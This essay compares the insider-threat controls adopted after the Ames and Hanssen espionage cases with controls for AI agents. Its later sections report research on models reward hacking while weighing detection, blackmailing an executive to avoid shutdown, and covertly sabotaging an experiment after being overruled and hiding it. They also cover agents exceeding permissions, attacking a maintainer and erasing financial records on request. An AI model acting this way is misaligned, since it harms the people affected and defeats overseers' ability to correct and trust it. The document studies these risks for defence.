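# Insider-threat controls after Ames and Hanssen: which ones carry over to AI agents

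## The two spies and the controls that failed to stop them

An insider is someone or something that can do harm through access that an employer or owner has legitimately given it. Intelligence services have long faced this problem because their staff hold the secrets that foreign governments most want to buy. The standard American cases are Aldrich Ames of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), who sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 to 1994, and Robert Hanssen of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), who did so with long breaks between 1979 and 2001. Both relied mostly on access that came with their jobs. After the arrests, official inquiries identified the safeguards that had failed and called for better ones: tighter limits on who could read what, access records that someone would actually review, financial checks, and repeated vetting of staff.

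AI agents now raise the same problem. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, accounts and files to complete tasks with little human direction. It needs permissions to be useful, but whoever grants them may have no solid reason to trust it. AI control means limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it is not trustworthy. The reforms that followed Ames and Hanssen are an obvious source of methods, but they were designed for people, who have bank accounts, marriages and pensions, and even with people they had mixed results.

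### Aldrich Ames

Ames's father worked for the CIA, and Ames took a summer filing job there at sixteen. He joined full time in 1962 and later trained as an operations officer, whose work is to recruit and handle foreign sources. He was not good at recruiting. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes a poor first posting in Turkey, some strong years in New York, and then a weak tour in Mexico City marked by heavy drinking. In September 1983 the agency nonetheless made him chief of the counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations at headquarters. The branch checked whether the CIA's Soviet sources were genuine and whether anyone had exposed them, so its chief had access to every CIA operation worldwide that involved Soviet intelligence officers.

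By early 1985 Ames had debts from a divorce and a new household, and he was thinking of selling information. The CIA and the FBI had approved his contacts with Soviet diplomats in Washington so that he could assess them as possible sources, which gave him a pretext for meeting Soviet officials. On 16 April 1985 he walked into the Soviet embassy, asked for one of these diplomats, an arms-control specialist named Sergey Chuvakhin, and handed the duty officer an envelope addressed to the embassy's senior officer from the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service. The envelope contained notes on two or three supposed CIA sources whom the CIA believed the KGB controlled, a page from an internal CIA directory with Ames's name highlighted, and a request for $50,000, which the KGB paid a month later.

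Ames later called this a one-time swindle, since he thought the information was worthless. But in his next delivery, on 13 June, he gave Chuvakhin documents identifying more than ten top-level CIA and FBI sources, without any prompting from the KGB. He had carried five to seven pounds of cables out of headquarters in plastic bags, knowing that nobody still inspected what staff took out of the building. He exposed the sources partly to protect himself, because a CIA source inside the KGB was the person most likely to find out about him and report it.

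The arrests in Moscow began within months. Their speed puzzled the CIA's spy-catchers, who expected the KGB to protect a valuable spy by leaving most of the people he had named alone for a while. The CIA could at first blame Edward Lee Howard, whom it had trained for a Moscow posting and then dismissed in 1983. Howard had also gone to the KGB in 1985, and he fled the country that September. But he had never known about several of the sources who were disappearing, and by the end of 1985 the division that ran Soviet operations understood that he could not explain all the losses. A later joint CIA and FBI analysis found that as many as 30 operations were compromised or abandoned in suspicious circumstances in 1985 and 1986, and the Senate committee counted ten executed agents.

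It took eight more years to arrest Ames. In January 1986 the CIA sharply cut the number of people who could see its new Soviet cases, and that autumn it assigned four people to study the losses, but they drew up no formal list of suspects. The KGB fed the CIA false explanations, including carelessness by CIA officers. Ames spent 1986 to 1989 in Rome, where he carried documents out of the office in shopping bags, and then held several sensitive jobs at headquarters. In November 1989 a colleague reported that he was living beyond his means. The inquiry into his finances stalled more than once, and the wider search intensified only in 1991, when CIA and FBI officers formed a joint team. In August 1992 the team matched his bank deposits to his meetings with Chuvakhin.

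The FBI took over the case in 1993, searched Ames's household rubbish and found a torn note about a secret meeting. It arrested him on 21 February 1994, shortly before he was due to travel to Moscow for a conference. He pleaded guilty that April and received a life sentence. He died on 5 January 2026, aged 84, according to the Associated Press's *CIA turncoat Aldrich Ames, who sold U.S. secrets to the Soviets, dies* (2026) and HSToday's *Aldrich Ames, CIA's Most Damaging Spy, Dies at 84 in Federal Prison* (2026), which gives the place as the federal prison at Cumberland, Maryland.

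### Robert Hanssen

The FBI is responsible for catching spies inside the United States, and Hanssen spent most of his career in the part of it that worked against Soviet intelligence. The most detailed public account of him is *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Office of the Inspector General at the Department of Justice (DOJ), the FBI's parent department. He was a qualified accountant and former Chicago police officer who joined the FBI in January 1976. Colleagues knew him as a dour, devout, politically conservative father of six who was unusually good with computers and awkward with people. He kept getting jobs that gave him access to a lot of information, such as managing a counterintelligence database in New York or preparing budget papers that drew on every part of the FBI's intelligence division.

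Hanssen spied in three periods. The first began in November 1979, eight months after he moved to a counterintelligence squad in New York, when he delivered a package to an officer of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. The most important secret he gave away in that period was the identity of a long-serving FBI source inside the GRU. In the spring of 1981 his wife found him reading a GRU message in their basement, and he broke off contact.

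Hanssen did the most harm in his second period of spying, from October 1985 to December 1991. He wrote to the KGB without giving his name and went by "Ramon" or "Ramon Garcia". Over six years he handed over thousands of pages and dozens of computer disks. They covered American strategy for nuclear war, new weapons technology, the names of Soviet officers working for the United States, the whereabouts of KGB defectors, and the FBI's investigation of Felix Bloch, a senior diplomat suspected of spying. Within the first two months he had named Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, two KGB officers who were then the FBI's most important Soviet sources. Ames had already named both men that June, and the Soviets executed them.

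Three insiders, Howard, Ames and Hanssen, were behind the losses of 1985 and 1986, so anyone looking for a single leak was bound to find cases that one leak could not explain.

Hanssen stopped spying in December 1991, as the Soviet Union collapsed and the FBI and CIA began a new joint mole hunt that he knew about. In 1993 he tried to start again. He approached a GRU officer in the garage of the man's apartment building, said he was an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB as Ramon Garcia, and tried to give him a package. The officer refused it, the Russians lodged a diplomatic protest, and the FBI opened an investigation that did not lead to Hanssen.

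Hanssen's third period of spying ran from 1999 to 2001. By then the FBI had sidelined him as its liaison to a State Department office, where he had a few hours' work a day and no supervision. But his desktop computer was connected to Automated Case Support (ACS), the FBI's case-file system, introduced in 1995. He found most of what he sold in these years by searching ACS, and he also searched it for his own name. The FBI was looking hard for the spy but had focused on an innocent CIA officer. Late in 2000 it received information that identified Hanssen. It offered him a senior post to bring him back to headquarters, where it could watch him. It arrested him on 18 February 2001, two months before his mandatory retirement, after he had left a package at a dead drop (a hiding place that lets a spy and a handler exchange things without meeting). A court sentenced him to life in May 2002, and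 he died in prison in 2023, according to the Associated Press.

According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, Hanssen betrayed dozens of human sources, at least three of whom the Soviets executed. Routine checks caught neither him nor Ames. A colleague's tip and patient work on bank records exposed Ames, and investigators identified Hanssen only after they obtained information that pointed directly to him.

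### The inquiries and what they could see

Most of what outsiders know about how Ames and Hanssen spied undetected comes from five public US government documents. Four of these are unclassified versions of longer classified work.

At the request of the Senate committee's two leaders, a team of twelve under CIA Inspector General Frederick Hitz interviewed more than 300 people, including Ames, and reviewed about 45,000 pages of documents. Until Ames pleaded guilty, the team could use only old files and people who would not be witnesses at a trial, which left about five months for everything else. The full report, dated September 1994, is more than 450 pages long. The public has only an unclassified abstract, organised as questions and answers.

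The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its report on 1 November 1994. Its staff wrote the report, and all members agreed to the conclusions. The committee held closed hearings, read transcripts of the FBI's debriefings of Ames, and had the record of an interview with him by its chairman, Dennis DeConcini. It also acknowledged that it had relied heavily on Hitz, so when the two reports agree on a fact, there may be only one investigation behind it. The CIA read the Senate draft before publication and asked for changes to protect secrets. The committee believed that none of these changes altered the substance, but most of the documents cited in the footnotes were still classified when the report came out.

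After Hanssen's arrest, the attorney general, John Ashcroft, asked William Webster to lead an outside review. Webster had run the FBI from 1978 to 1987 and the CIA from 1987 to 1991, years in which both spies were active. The Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs, usually called the Webster Commission, published *A Review of FBI Security Programs* in March 2002. Webster and six other commissioners had a staff of 35, who conducted about 400 interviews and spoke with Hanssen four times. The commission compared the FBI with the CIA, the National Security Agency, the State Department and the Air Force's investigative office, and found it well behind. Most of the commission's work is in classified appendices.

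The Justice Department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, whose office is separate from the FBI, led the department's August 2003 review. His team obtained more than 368,000 pages from five agencies, conducted more than 200 interviews and questioned Hanssen at length. The full 674-page report is classified Top Secret because it discusses the sources involved in the case. The team also wrote a 383-page Secret version and a 31-page public summary.

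Four years later, the same office checked whether the FBI had followed its recommendations. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007) has a 97-page Secret version and a 41-page public one. It draws on the FBI's own progress reports, further information the inspectors requested, and interviews with FBI managers. It also examines the case of Leandro Aragoncillo, an FBI analyst arrested in 2005 for passing documents to Philippine officials. His arrest delayed the review but let the inspectors test the FBI's assurances against a recent case. The review found that the FBI had made significant progress on most recommendations but had not fully carried out some of the most important ones.

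The two Hanssen inquiries disagree on small points. The Webster Commission starts the third period in October 1999, dates the guilty plea to 3 July 2001 and puts his takings at about $600,000 in cash and diamonds. The 2003 review has him back in touch with the KGB in July 1999 and pleading guilty on 6 July 2001. It offers no grand total, only at least $21,000 for the first period, at least $500,000 and three diamonds for the second, and a $50,000 payment in the third. The commission was examining security programmes, while the inspector general's team set out to reconstruct a career, so the 2003 dates and sums are the better ones to follow. (The figure of $1.4 million that often appears in the press seems to include some $800,000 that the Russians were supposedly keeping for him in a Moscow bank.)

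All this material relies heavily on the word of two professional liars. Records show that Hanssen never took a polygraph, but we have only his word, given to his debriefers, that a real risk of detection would have stopped him. Ames likewise said that he might not have started in April 1985 had he known that a polygraph test was coming the next year. Both were talking under plea agreements that required them to cooperate, and a convicted spy may find it easier to discuss weak security than himself. The inspectors also doubted some of what they heard. When Hanssen said that guilt made him stop in 1991, they pointed out that the Soviet collapse and the new hunt had just made spying more dangerous. The spies' claims about deterrence deserve less weight than the documentary evidence that checks were not run.

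### Two careless men

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded in 2003 that Hanssen escaped detection for two decades because of longstanding faults in the FBI's counterintelligence work and "a deeply flawed FBI internal security program", not because he was a "master spy". He repeatedly took risks. He set up an FBI camera on a drop site that he was using himself. In 1986 he used an FBI telephone line and answering machine to communicate with the KGB. He suggested that the KGB try to recruit his best friend, a military attaché, which could have led anyone who looked into it back to him. In 1993 he told a Russian officer in person that he was an FBI agent with a history of espionage.

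The CIA Inspector General had reached much the same view of the Ames case nine years earlier, finding that the arrest took so long "not because he was careful and crafty, but because the Agency effort was inadequate". Ames left classified files on a subway train and flew with incriminating papers and large amounts of cash in his luggage. He also failed to report many of his meetings with Soviet officials, and his supervisors and the FBI noticed this but did not press the matter.

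According to the inspector general's 2003 report, the FBI's underlying mistake was to base its security on trust. Other agencies required regular polygraph tests, financial disclosures and serious repeat background checks, and they reviewed how staff used their computers. The FBI vetted people when it hired them and then assumed they would stay loyal. The inspector general made 21 recommendations for a programme based on deterrence and detection instead. One was to create a permanent unit that would ask every day whether there was evidence of a spy inside the FBI.

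Ordinary controls would probably have caught Ames and Hanssen much sooner if anyone had applied them, which is some reason to borrow those controls for AI agents. The inquiries could hardly show whether the controls would also catch a careful insider, because they examined spies who had been sloppy and whom the government eventually caught. Hanssen did take some precautions, such as hiding his name from his Russian handlers and using what he knew about the FBI's methods. The clues also look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. When the joint team began work in 1991, it had to consider 198 CIA employees who had known about the lost cases. Ames was on every member's shortlist, but some members suspected others more.

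### A few terms, and the controls

The Webster Commission wanted to reduce the harm a traitor could do and to shorten the time between betrayal and discovery. It did not expect to end spying. AI control has a similar aim, and it also starts from the possibility that an insider may already be untrustworthy. Four older terms from government and computer security come up often in both settings.

Under the need-to-know rule, people with a clearance, the official permission to see classified material, may see only the information their job requires. Hanssen broke this rule almost at once. While still on a criminal squad in New York, he spent hours in an open file room reading Soviet espionage cases.

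Compartmentalization means dividing information so that each insider can reach only part of it. The CIA did this with its new Soviet cases in January 1986. But the CIA Inspector General found that too much compartmentalization had further distanced the two CIA offices that most needed to share information about Ames.

Least privilege, the computer-security form of need to know, gives each account only the permissions its task requires. Ames once logged on in a new job and was surprised to find that he could read files on double agents.

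An audit log records who searched for, opened, copied or changed what, and when. Reading the log is a separate step, called audit review. The FBI's Automated Case Support system (ACS) could record what its users did, but the FBI reviewed those records only if someone had already made an allegation.

The table lists the controls in the order someone responsible for untrusted AI agents might adopt them, along with what the inquiries found missing in each case.

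| Control | Missing with Ames | Missing with Hanssen |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on access | Sensitive posts continued after suspicion arose; a computer account reached double-agent files outside his job | ACS opened thousands of classified documents that his State Department post did not require |
| Access records and audit review | Many of the papers he took were copies that no system tracked | The FBI could not tell who had known of its lost sources; nobody reviewed his ACS searches |
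| Secrecy of the investigation | Investigators hid their suspicions from him, but also from some of the managers who decided what he could see | Staff uploaded files on the hunt for the spy to ACS, where he read them |
| Monitoring of money | One investigator, often on other work, handled the financial inquiry | The FBI never asked him for a detailed financial disclosure |
| Vetting and polygraphs | He passed tests in 1986 and 1991; the 1991 examiners lacked the background findings | No polygraph and a single reinvestigation in 25 years |
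| Collecting and acting on warnings | Supervisors kept most of his drinking and rule-breaking out of the official record | His security violations left no trace in his personnel or security file |
| Upkeep over the years | The CIA had dropped random exit searches because staff found them inconvenient | Known faults in ACS dated from 1995 and remained in 2003 |

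## How to tell whether a control carries over from people to AI agents

The inquiries' recommendations were meant for employees. Three questions help show whether a given control would also work on an AI agent. Does the control prevent harm, detect it, or deter the insider from attempting it? What must be true of the insider for the control to work? Is that also true of an AI agent?

### The three questions

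Prevention makes a harmful act impossible, or at least harder. If Hanssen's computer at the State Department had been unable to open espionage files, he could not have sold their contents, whatever he wanted or feared. Detection leaves the act possible but lets someone notice it, ideally soon enough to limit the damage. Deterrence leads an insider to decide against the act because they expect to get caught and want to avoid the consequences.

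Many controls do more than one of these things. A routine review of computer searches would have detected Hanssen looking up his own name, and might have deterred him if he had known about it. The effects are worth separating because one may carry over to AI agents when another does not.

The second question is harder because controls on employees rely on facts about people so ordinary that nobody writes them down. Five of these facts matter most here.

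| What the insider must have | A control that depends on it | How an AI agent differs |
|---|---|---|
| One body | Bag searches at the exit | It carries nothing through a door, and nobody can arrest it |
| One lasting identity | A personnel file that follows an employee between jobs | It may fill several roles, and many copies of it may run at once |
| Human speed | Checks every year or every five years | It can do a great deal between two checks |
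| A motive such as money | Financial disclosure | It has no debts and no family to support |
| Fear of punishment | The threat of dismissal and prison | It is unclear whether any consequence matters to it |

Speed is the easiest of these to underrate. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, Hanssen spent more than a year collecting the ACS documents he handed over in his last successful exchange, in November 2000. Monthly reviews of his searches would have given the FBI a dozen chances to catch him, but an agent with the same access could copy the same documents in minutes.

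Controls that depend on identity can also be hard to apply to AI agents. In June 2026 Google DeepMind published a plan to protect itself against its own agents. In *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*, Kahn (2026) reported how two of the company's managers think agents differ from people. Rohin Shah, who leads its safety and alignment work, said that the company had borrowed a lot from insider security but that "AI is systematically different from humans". Four Flynn, who runs security and privacy, gave the example of permissions. Companies usually attach these to a job, and some now give an agent the same permissions as the employee it works for. This stops working when it is unclear whom the agent is working for, or when one agent does tasks that used to belong to several jobs.

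A "no" to the third question does not always rule a control out, because another method may serve the same purpose. A bag search, for example, only works on someone who has to carry the papers out. An agent has no bag, but the data it sends out still has to pass through some connection, where someone can inspect it. Controls that depend on fear of punishment are much harder to replace in this way.

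### What deterrence meant for Hanssen

The inspectors who studied Hanssen found that the FBI had "essentially no deterrence" to espionage between 1979 and 2001, and that this played a significant part in his decision to spy. They quoted him telling his debriefers that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was "very great".

His conduct partly supports this. He stopped spying in 1981 and again in 1991, both times just after the risk of exposure had risen. In the early 1990s, while running a unit at headquarters, he hacked into the hard drives of colleagues and supervisors. He then grew nervous and reported it himself, pretending that he had been demonstrating a flaw in the FBI's computer security, and nobody questioned the story.

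At other times the risk seemed to have little effect on him. In 1993 he asked FBI colleagues to run computer searches on the same Russian officer he had approached in the garage. In the spring of 1999 he found the FBI's hunt for the spy in ACS, saw that its target was a CIA officer, and took this as a reason to resume spying. He said that he wanted to save the suspect by warning the KGB, and that the case gave him the excitement he craved. He was also badly in debt. He had therefore learned of a hunt shortly before he stopped in 1991 and again shortly before he resumed in 1999, though one difference is that the second hunt was plainly after somebody else.

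If that reading is right, Hanssen's own estimate of his chance of being caught restrained him, and rules and a security office did little by themselves. Even then, deterrence had limits. The inspectors thought the personality he brought to the FBI probably did more to start him spying than anything that happened to him there.

### What might deter a model

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard account of deterrence in 1968. A rational actor obeys a rule when the expected penalty is larger than the expected gain from breaking it, or *pF* > *b*, where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *F* the penalty and *b* the gain. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) compares this account with two others that could also explain how models behave. One is the psychologist Tom Tyler's view that people obey mainly because they regard an authority as legitimate. The other is that laws and social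 norms work by expressing what a community expects. The paper also cites a well-known failure of Becker's account among humans, in which a daycare introduced a fine for late pickup and more parents came late because they treated the fine as a price.

All three terms are hard to estimate for a model. Hanssen stood to lose his freedom, pension and reputation, and he would be there to suffer the loss. An agent's run may end when its task does, so a threat to stop that run takes little away. Its owner could threaten to retrain or replace the model, but that is a penalty only if the model's choices depend on avoiding it. The model also has to take the chance of detection into account when it acts.

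The most direct evidence comes from *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which applied theories of crime to reward hacking, where a model cheats on a task to get a good score. A warning cue cut the cheating rate of one model, Kimi K3, from 95% to 43%, but had no effect on models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Those two had cited deterrence more often than the other models as their reason for refusing to cheat, so a model's stated reasons were a poor guide to what would restrain it. A shutdown threat also had no effect, but this is evidence against deterrence only if shutdown was the penalty for cheating rather than for failing the task.

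The same paper draws on research finding that human offenders respond to how likely they think they are to get caught, not to the announcement of a sanction. For AI agents, it suggests building safeguards into their environment instead of their instructions. For most purposes, that means giving up on deterrence and relying on prevention and detection.

Experiments with punishment in games support the same conclusion. In a public goods game, players choose how much to contribute to a common pot that benefits everyone, so a selfish player does best by contributing nothing. In some versions, players can pay to fine one another. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that this option raised people's final-round contributions by about twelve tokens but lowered those of AI agents by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model.

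*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found a similar reversal across eleven models. Contributions tended to fall furthest in the models that spent most on punishing, with a rank correlation of −0.84. Two small models never paid to punish, and their contributions did not change. A fine in tokens is a much weaker penalty than a ruined career, but it does change how people behave in the same game.

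So a warning can work on some models, but Kimi K3 still cheated in 43% of cases, and an owner would have to test each new model to learn whether the warning had any effect. An insider who expects scrutiny can also respond by hiding better, as Hanssen did when he searched ACS for his own name and address. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) describes a similar case that the AI company Anthropic reported from its own testing. One of its models cheated on a training task even though it had apparently considered the risk of getting caught. A tool that partly translates a model's internal activity into words indicated that the model was considering how to avoid detection.

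If warning a model that it is being watched improves its behavior, the warning also makes test results harder to interpret. The model's owner learns little from them about how it behaves when it believes nobody is watching.

### Models under threat of replacement

For a model, the closest equivalent to dismissal is replacement. The best-known evidence on how models react to it is a study Anthropic published in June 2025 on agentic misalignment, its term for harmful acts by an AI agent that its operator did not authorise. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reported that Anthropic had put 16 models from developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI into simulated workplaces.

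In the main scenario, the model controlled a fictional company's email account. It learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down at five o'clock that afternoon and was having an affair. Its realistic options were to accept the shutdown or blackmail him over the affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In other scenarios, some models helped with corporate espionage. In the most extreme one, most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved an executive's life.

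Anthropic acknowledged that the setup was artificial. Its researchers had deliberately left the models a choice between failure and harm, and they wrote that real workplaces usually offer other options, such as raising the problem with someone. (Agents can be given such an option through an escalation channel to an independent reviewer.) The researchers called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived". The percentages measure what models did when faced with that choice, not how often agents face it.

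The study also did not test deterrence, because the shutdown was not a penalty for anything the model had done, and good behaviour would not have prevented it. However, an employee who knows that dismissal is certain has less to lose by misbehaving, and the threat of replacement may have affected these models similarly. Anyone who plans to deter agents by threatening to switch them off should take that possibility seriously.

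Later work from Anthropic, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the behaviour came mainly from gaps in safety training, not from the models trying to protect themselves. Claude 4's training had consisted largely of ordinary chat, with almost no examples of a model using tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have fallen back on its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about machines that resist their makers, and to have continued the scenario as if it were the opening of a dramatic story. In a related test, in which the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

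If this is correct, a threat does not affect such a model the way it would affect a frightened employee. It may even backfire by making the situation look more like the story.

Training has since eliminated blackmail in this particular test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, reports a perfect score for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5. Fear had little to do with the change. In one experiment on Claude Sonnet 4, training on examples of a model declining to misbehave lowered the rate of misconduct across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the values behind the refusal, the rate fell to about 3%. This result looks more like Tyler's account of obedience than Becker's, though the resemblance may be superficial.

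The perfect scores deserve some caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero on the blackmail test after training on scenarios built to resemble it, but in situations unlike those scenarios it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training this close to a test makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer in general. Anthropic also acknowledges that its audits cannot yet rule out a Claude model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

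Newer models still misbehave in newer scenarios. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested models from six developers. In one simulation, an agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment and its managers had overruled it. The researchers ran this 20 times on each of twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did in their 200 combined runs. Open defiance was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 runs but told the team.

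These figures do not rank the models. The researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario using a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low score may only mean that nobody found the version that makes that model fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. The researchers mention one incident outside the laboratory. After a volunteer who maintains a widely used software library rejected an AI agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on the volunteer to try to force them to accept it.

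### Is an AI agent really an insider?

Almost everyone who has written about this accepts that the word "insider" fits AI agents. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (2025), a commentary by Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer for the British defence think tank, argues that the usual definition of an insider works for AI once "entity" replaces "person". Writers disagree about how much follows from that.

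Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, make the boldest claim. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, they call the risk from AI models in sensitive government work "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human staff pose. They argue that American policy defines insider risk by authorised access and by harm, whether witting or unwitting, so nobody has to prove intent. AI models now have that access, including to classified networks, and have shown in tests that they can do such harm. Most existing insider programmes cover only persons or personnel, so they leave out AI models. The memo concedes that a model that misbehaves in a controlled test may not do so in use.

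This is persuasive as a claim about damage, since a leaked file does the same harm whoever leaked it. But the same controls may not work, because a control has to act on the insider, not on the damage. The memo accordingly proposes different measures for people and models. For people, it lists established measures, including vetting against common guidelines and early contact with staff who seem to be heading for trouble. For models, it recommends adversarial testing, continuous monitoring, and measures that limit harm if the first two fail. All three work by prevention or detection and don't depend on the model being afraid.

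Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, a military college, also wants agencies to treat AI as a counterintelligence problem, but defines that problem more narrowly than Apollo, whose definition of insider harm can include an honest mistake. Graves considers a model's invented answer an accuracy problem, and sees a counterintelligence problem only when a system has trusted access, some discretion, and enough influence to shape what the institution believes, and its workings are hard to inspect.

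The choice of definition affects how many incidents there are to explain. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) reports that most of the events Google DeepMind's monitoring flagged came from causes such as misunderstanding or overeagerness to finish a task, rather than hostile intent. The wider definition, which includes harm without hostile intent, suits someone choosing controls, because a database owner needs protection from deletion whether or not the agent is hostile. It also further weakens the case for deterrence, because penalties can't deter an agent that doesn't know it is doing anything wrong.

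Graves also notes that models do not betray anyone for money, ideology, coercion or ego, the four motives counterintelligence officers traditionally look for. This is mostly right, and it means that many of the warning signs used in the hunt for Ames are missing. The overruled agents in the 2026 simulation may be an exception. They interfered with work they had objected to on ethical grounds, which in a person we would call conscience or ideology. This behaviour needs controlling whether or not the model holds anything like a conviction.

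Some harm requires no motive. In another of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder mislead his investors and removed the record of a $35,000 payment to him, simply because he asked. It refused only when he wanted it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting.

Graves weighs the missing motives against an advantage that spy-catchers never had. Researchers can study a model's training data, probe its internal activity, and pause, copy and question it in ways that were impossible with a human officer. The RUSI paper, however, predicts that AI insiders will be harder to find than human ones, because a model can absorb more information about how detection works and is better at spotting patterns in it. The two views are compatible for now. Inspection gives investigators an advantage only while their tools improve faster than models' ability to mislead those tools,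 and Graves accepts that being inspectable does not make AI safer than people by default.

Martin and Mercer describe personnel security as an underdeveloped field in which many customs have little solid evidence for them. A control can therefore pass all three questions and still be a poor one, because it never worked well on people either.

Some differences favour the people in charge of agents. *Control & Computer Security* is a public conversation between Steve Kelly, who joined the FBI at the end of 2001, months after Hanssen's arrest, and Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI control. Kelly pointed out that an employee has constitutional rights and a model does not, which matters for undercover tests. Shlegeris added that such tests are expensive to run on one person, but a model's owner can spread the cost over all the work its copies will ever do.

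The copies also create a problem the FBI did not face with Hanssen, whom it could watch while everyone else carried on working. Evidence against one copy of a model is evidence against all of them, and as Shlegeris put it, it is hard to fire everybody at once. An organisation that has handed most of its work to a single model may be too dependent on it to act on what it has detected.

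## Limiting what each agent can reach

Access limits work before anyone has grounds for suspicion, so they are a sensible first control for an AI agent that nobody has reason to trust. The CIA and the FBI both had such rules, but Ames and Hanssen gradually gained access to most of their agencies' secrets about Moscow through job changes, new computer systems and settings that nobody checked. Neither agency ever decided to give them that much access.

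### How two employees came to see so much

Computers added little to what Ames could steal for most of his years as a spy. He told the CIA's inspector general that the systems in his earlier posts had been no better than electric typewriters. In December 1991 he moved to the Counternarcotics Center, where the local network also carried the message traffic of the CIA's operations directorate. The CIA had disabled copying to floppy disks on the directorate's other networks, but not on this one. Either the wider access or the ability to copy might have been tolerable alone, but together they let Ames read more material and smuggle it out with much less risk. The inspector general concluded that Ames was arrested before he could take full advantage of them.

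The CIA also once extended Ames's computer access after managers in both the Counterintelligence Center and the Soviet division had voiced doubts about his trustworthiness. When he signed on, he was surprised that he could read double-agent cases, operations in which someone who appears to spy for one side is really working for the other. He had no established need to know this material, and he betrayed a good deal of it. His surprise suggests that no one had first compared the new account with his duties and told him what it opened. The people who doubted him apparently did not help decide what his account could do.

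Hanssen's access tended to outlast the jobs that had justified it. The Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs reported that before he approached the Russian officer in the garage in 1993, he went to a section where he used to work, signed on to a system he had set up there, and produced summaries of double-agent cases. In the late 1980s, after he told a Soviet defector things the defector should not have heard, people in his unit had informally kept sensitive material from him. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that this made little difference because nobody changed his official access.

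By the time Hanssen reached the State Department, he could get FBI documents through ACS, the bureau's computerized case system, without going to other offices. ACS was meant to hold the documents of every FBI investigation, criminal or intelligence, up to the level of Secret. Every FBI employee had a Top Secret clearance, and nearly all of them could use the system. The commission found no sign that Hanssen had broken into any ACS file or held administrator rights. He used a headquarters supervisor's ordinary access, which included cases normally restricted to a single field office. "Any clerk in the Bureau could come up with stuff on that system," he told the commission. He had an interest in blaming the FBI, but the commission's findings mostly support him on this point.

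### Two restrictions and the ways round them

The designers of ACS expected some files to need protection and provided two restrictions. A "P" restriction limited access to named people with a role in the case, and an "O" restriction limited access to staff of the office where the case originated.

ACS assigned each new case a default of P, O or no restriction, based on its classification number. Cases about human sources defaulted to P, for example, and internal disciplinary cases to O. If the default was no restriction, an agent could ask the support employee who opened the file to add one. For some types of case, including those about foreign counterintelligence sources, an outsider who ran a search would not learn that the case existed, and the agent in charge would receive a notice of the attempt.

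The commission thought these restrictions kept people out effectively when staff used them properly. The FBI even had trouble opening P files when nobody on the list was available. Most of the failures came from how the restrictions fitted into the rest of the FBI's work.

One weakness was that any case outside the protected categories was open to almost everyone by default. Agents could ask for a restriction, but many didn't know this. An information specialist at the FBI's Engineering Research Facility estimated that half the agents she supported had never heard of the option. Once she told them, they had her restrict about half their cases. This is one person's estimate from one site, but it suggests that many files were open only because agents didn't know they could restrict them. Even ACS instructors disagreed about how the restrictions worked.

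The FBI later decided that about 500 of the documents Hanssen opened should have been more tightly restricted. (The commission calls them documents in one passage and case files in another, and a case file can contain many documents.) He opened thousands of files in all, so even if every FBI agent had applied the rules perfectly, he could still have read much of what he saw, because FBI policy didn't restrict it.

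Rank also gave people access to restricted information. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that headquarters staff could easily override access restrictions, even when they had no need to know about the protected operations. In 2003, two years after Hanssen's arrest, every agent in the Counterintelligence Division at headquarters could still open every case in the division.

Copies also undermined restrictions in a less obvious way, because ACS restricted case files rather than individual documents. Staff often attached the same document to two files, one for the investigation and one for administration, and the administrative file was often unrestricted. For instance, the Washington Field Office's annual reports on its foreign sources described who the sources were and what they did, and classified information from these reports turned up in unrestricted administrative files.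 Hanssen searched administrative files and found confidential material that the FBI had probably restricted where it was originally filed.

Hanssen could learn about restricted documents without opening them. Staff who uploaded one often described it briefly in a field called "Attributes", which anyone could read, and he found these summaries "very revealing". Administrators had also removed words such as "Secret" from the search index, but this did little to stop him because he knew the names of the programmes and people he wanted to find.

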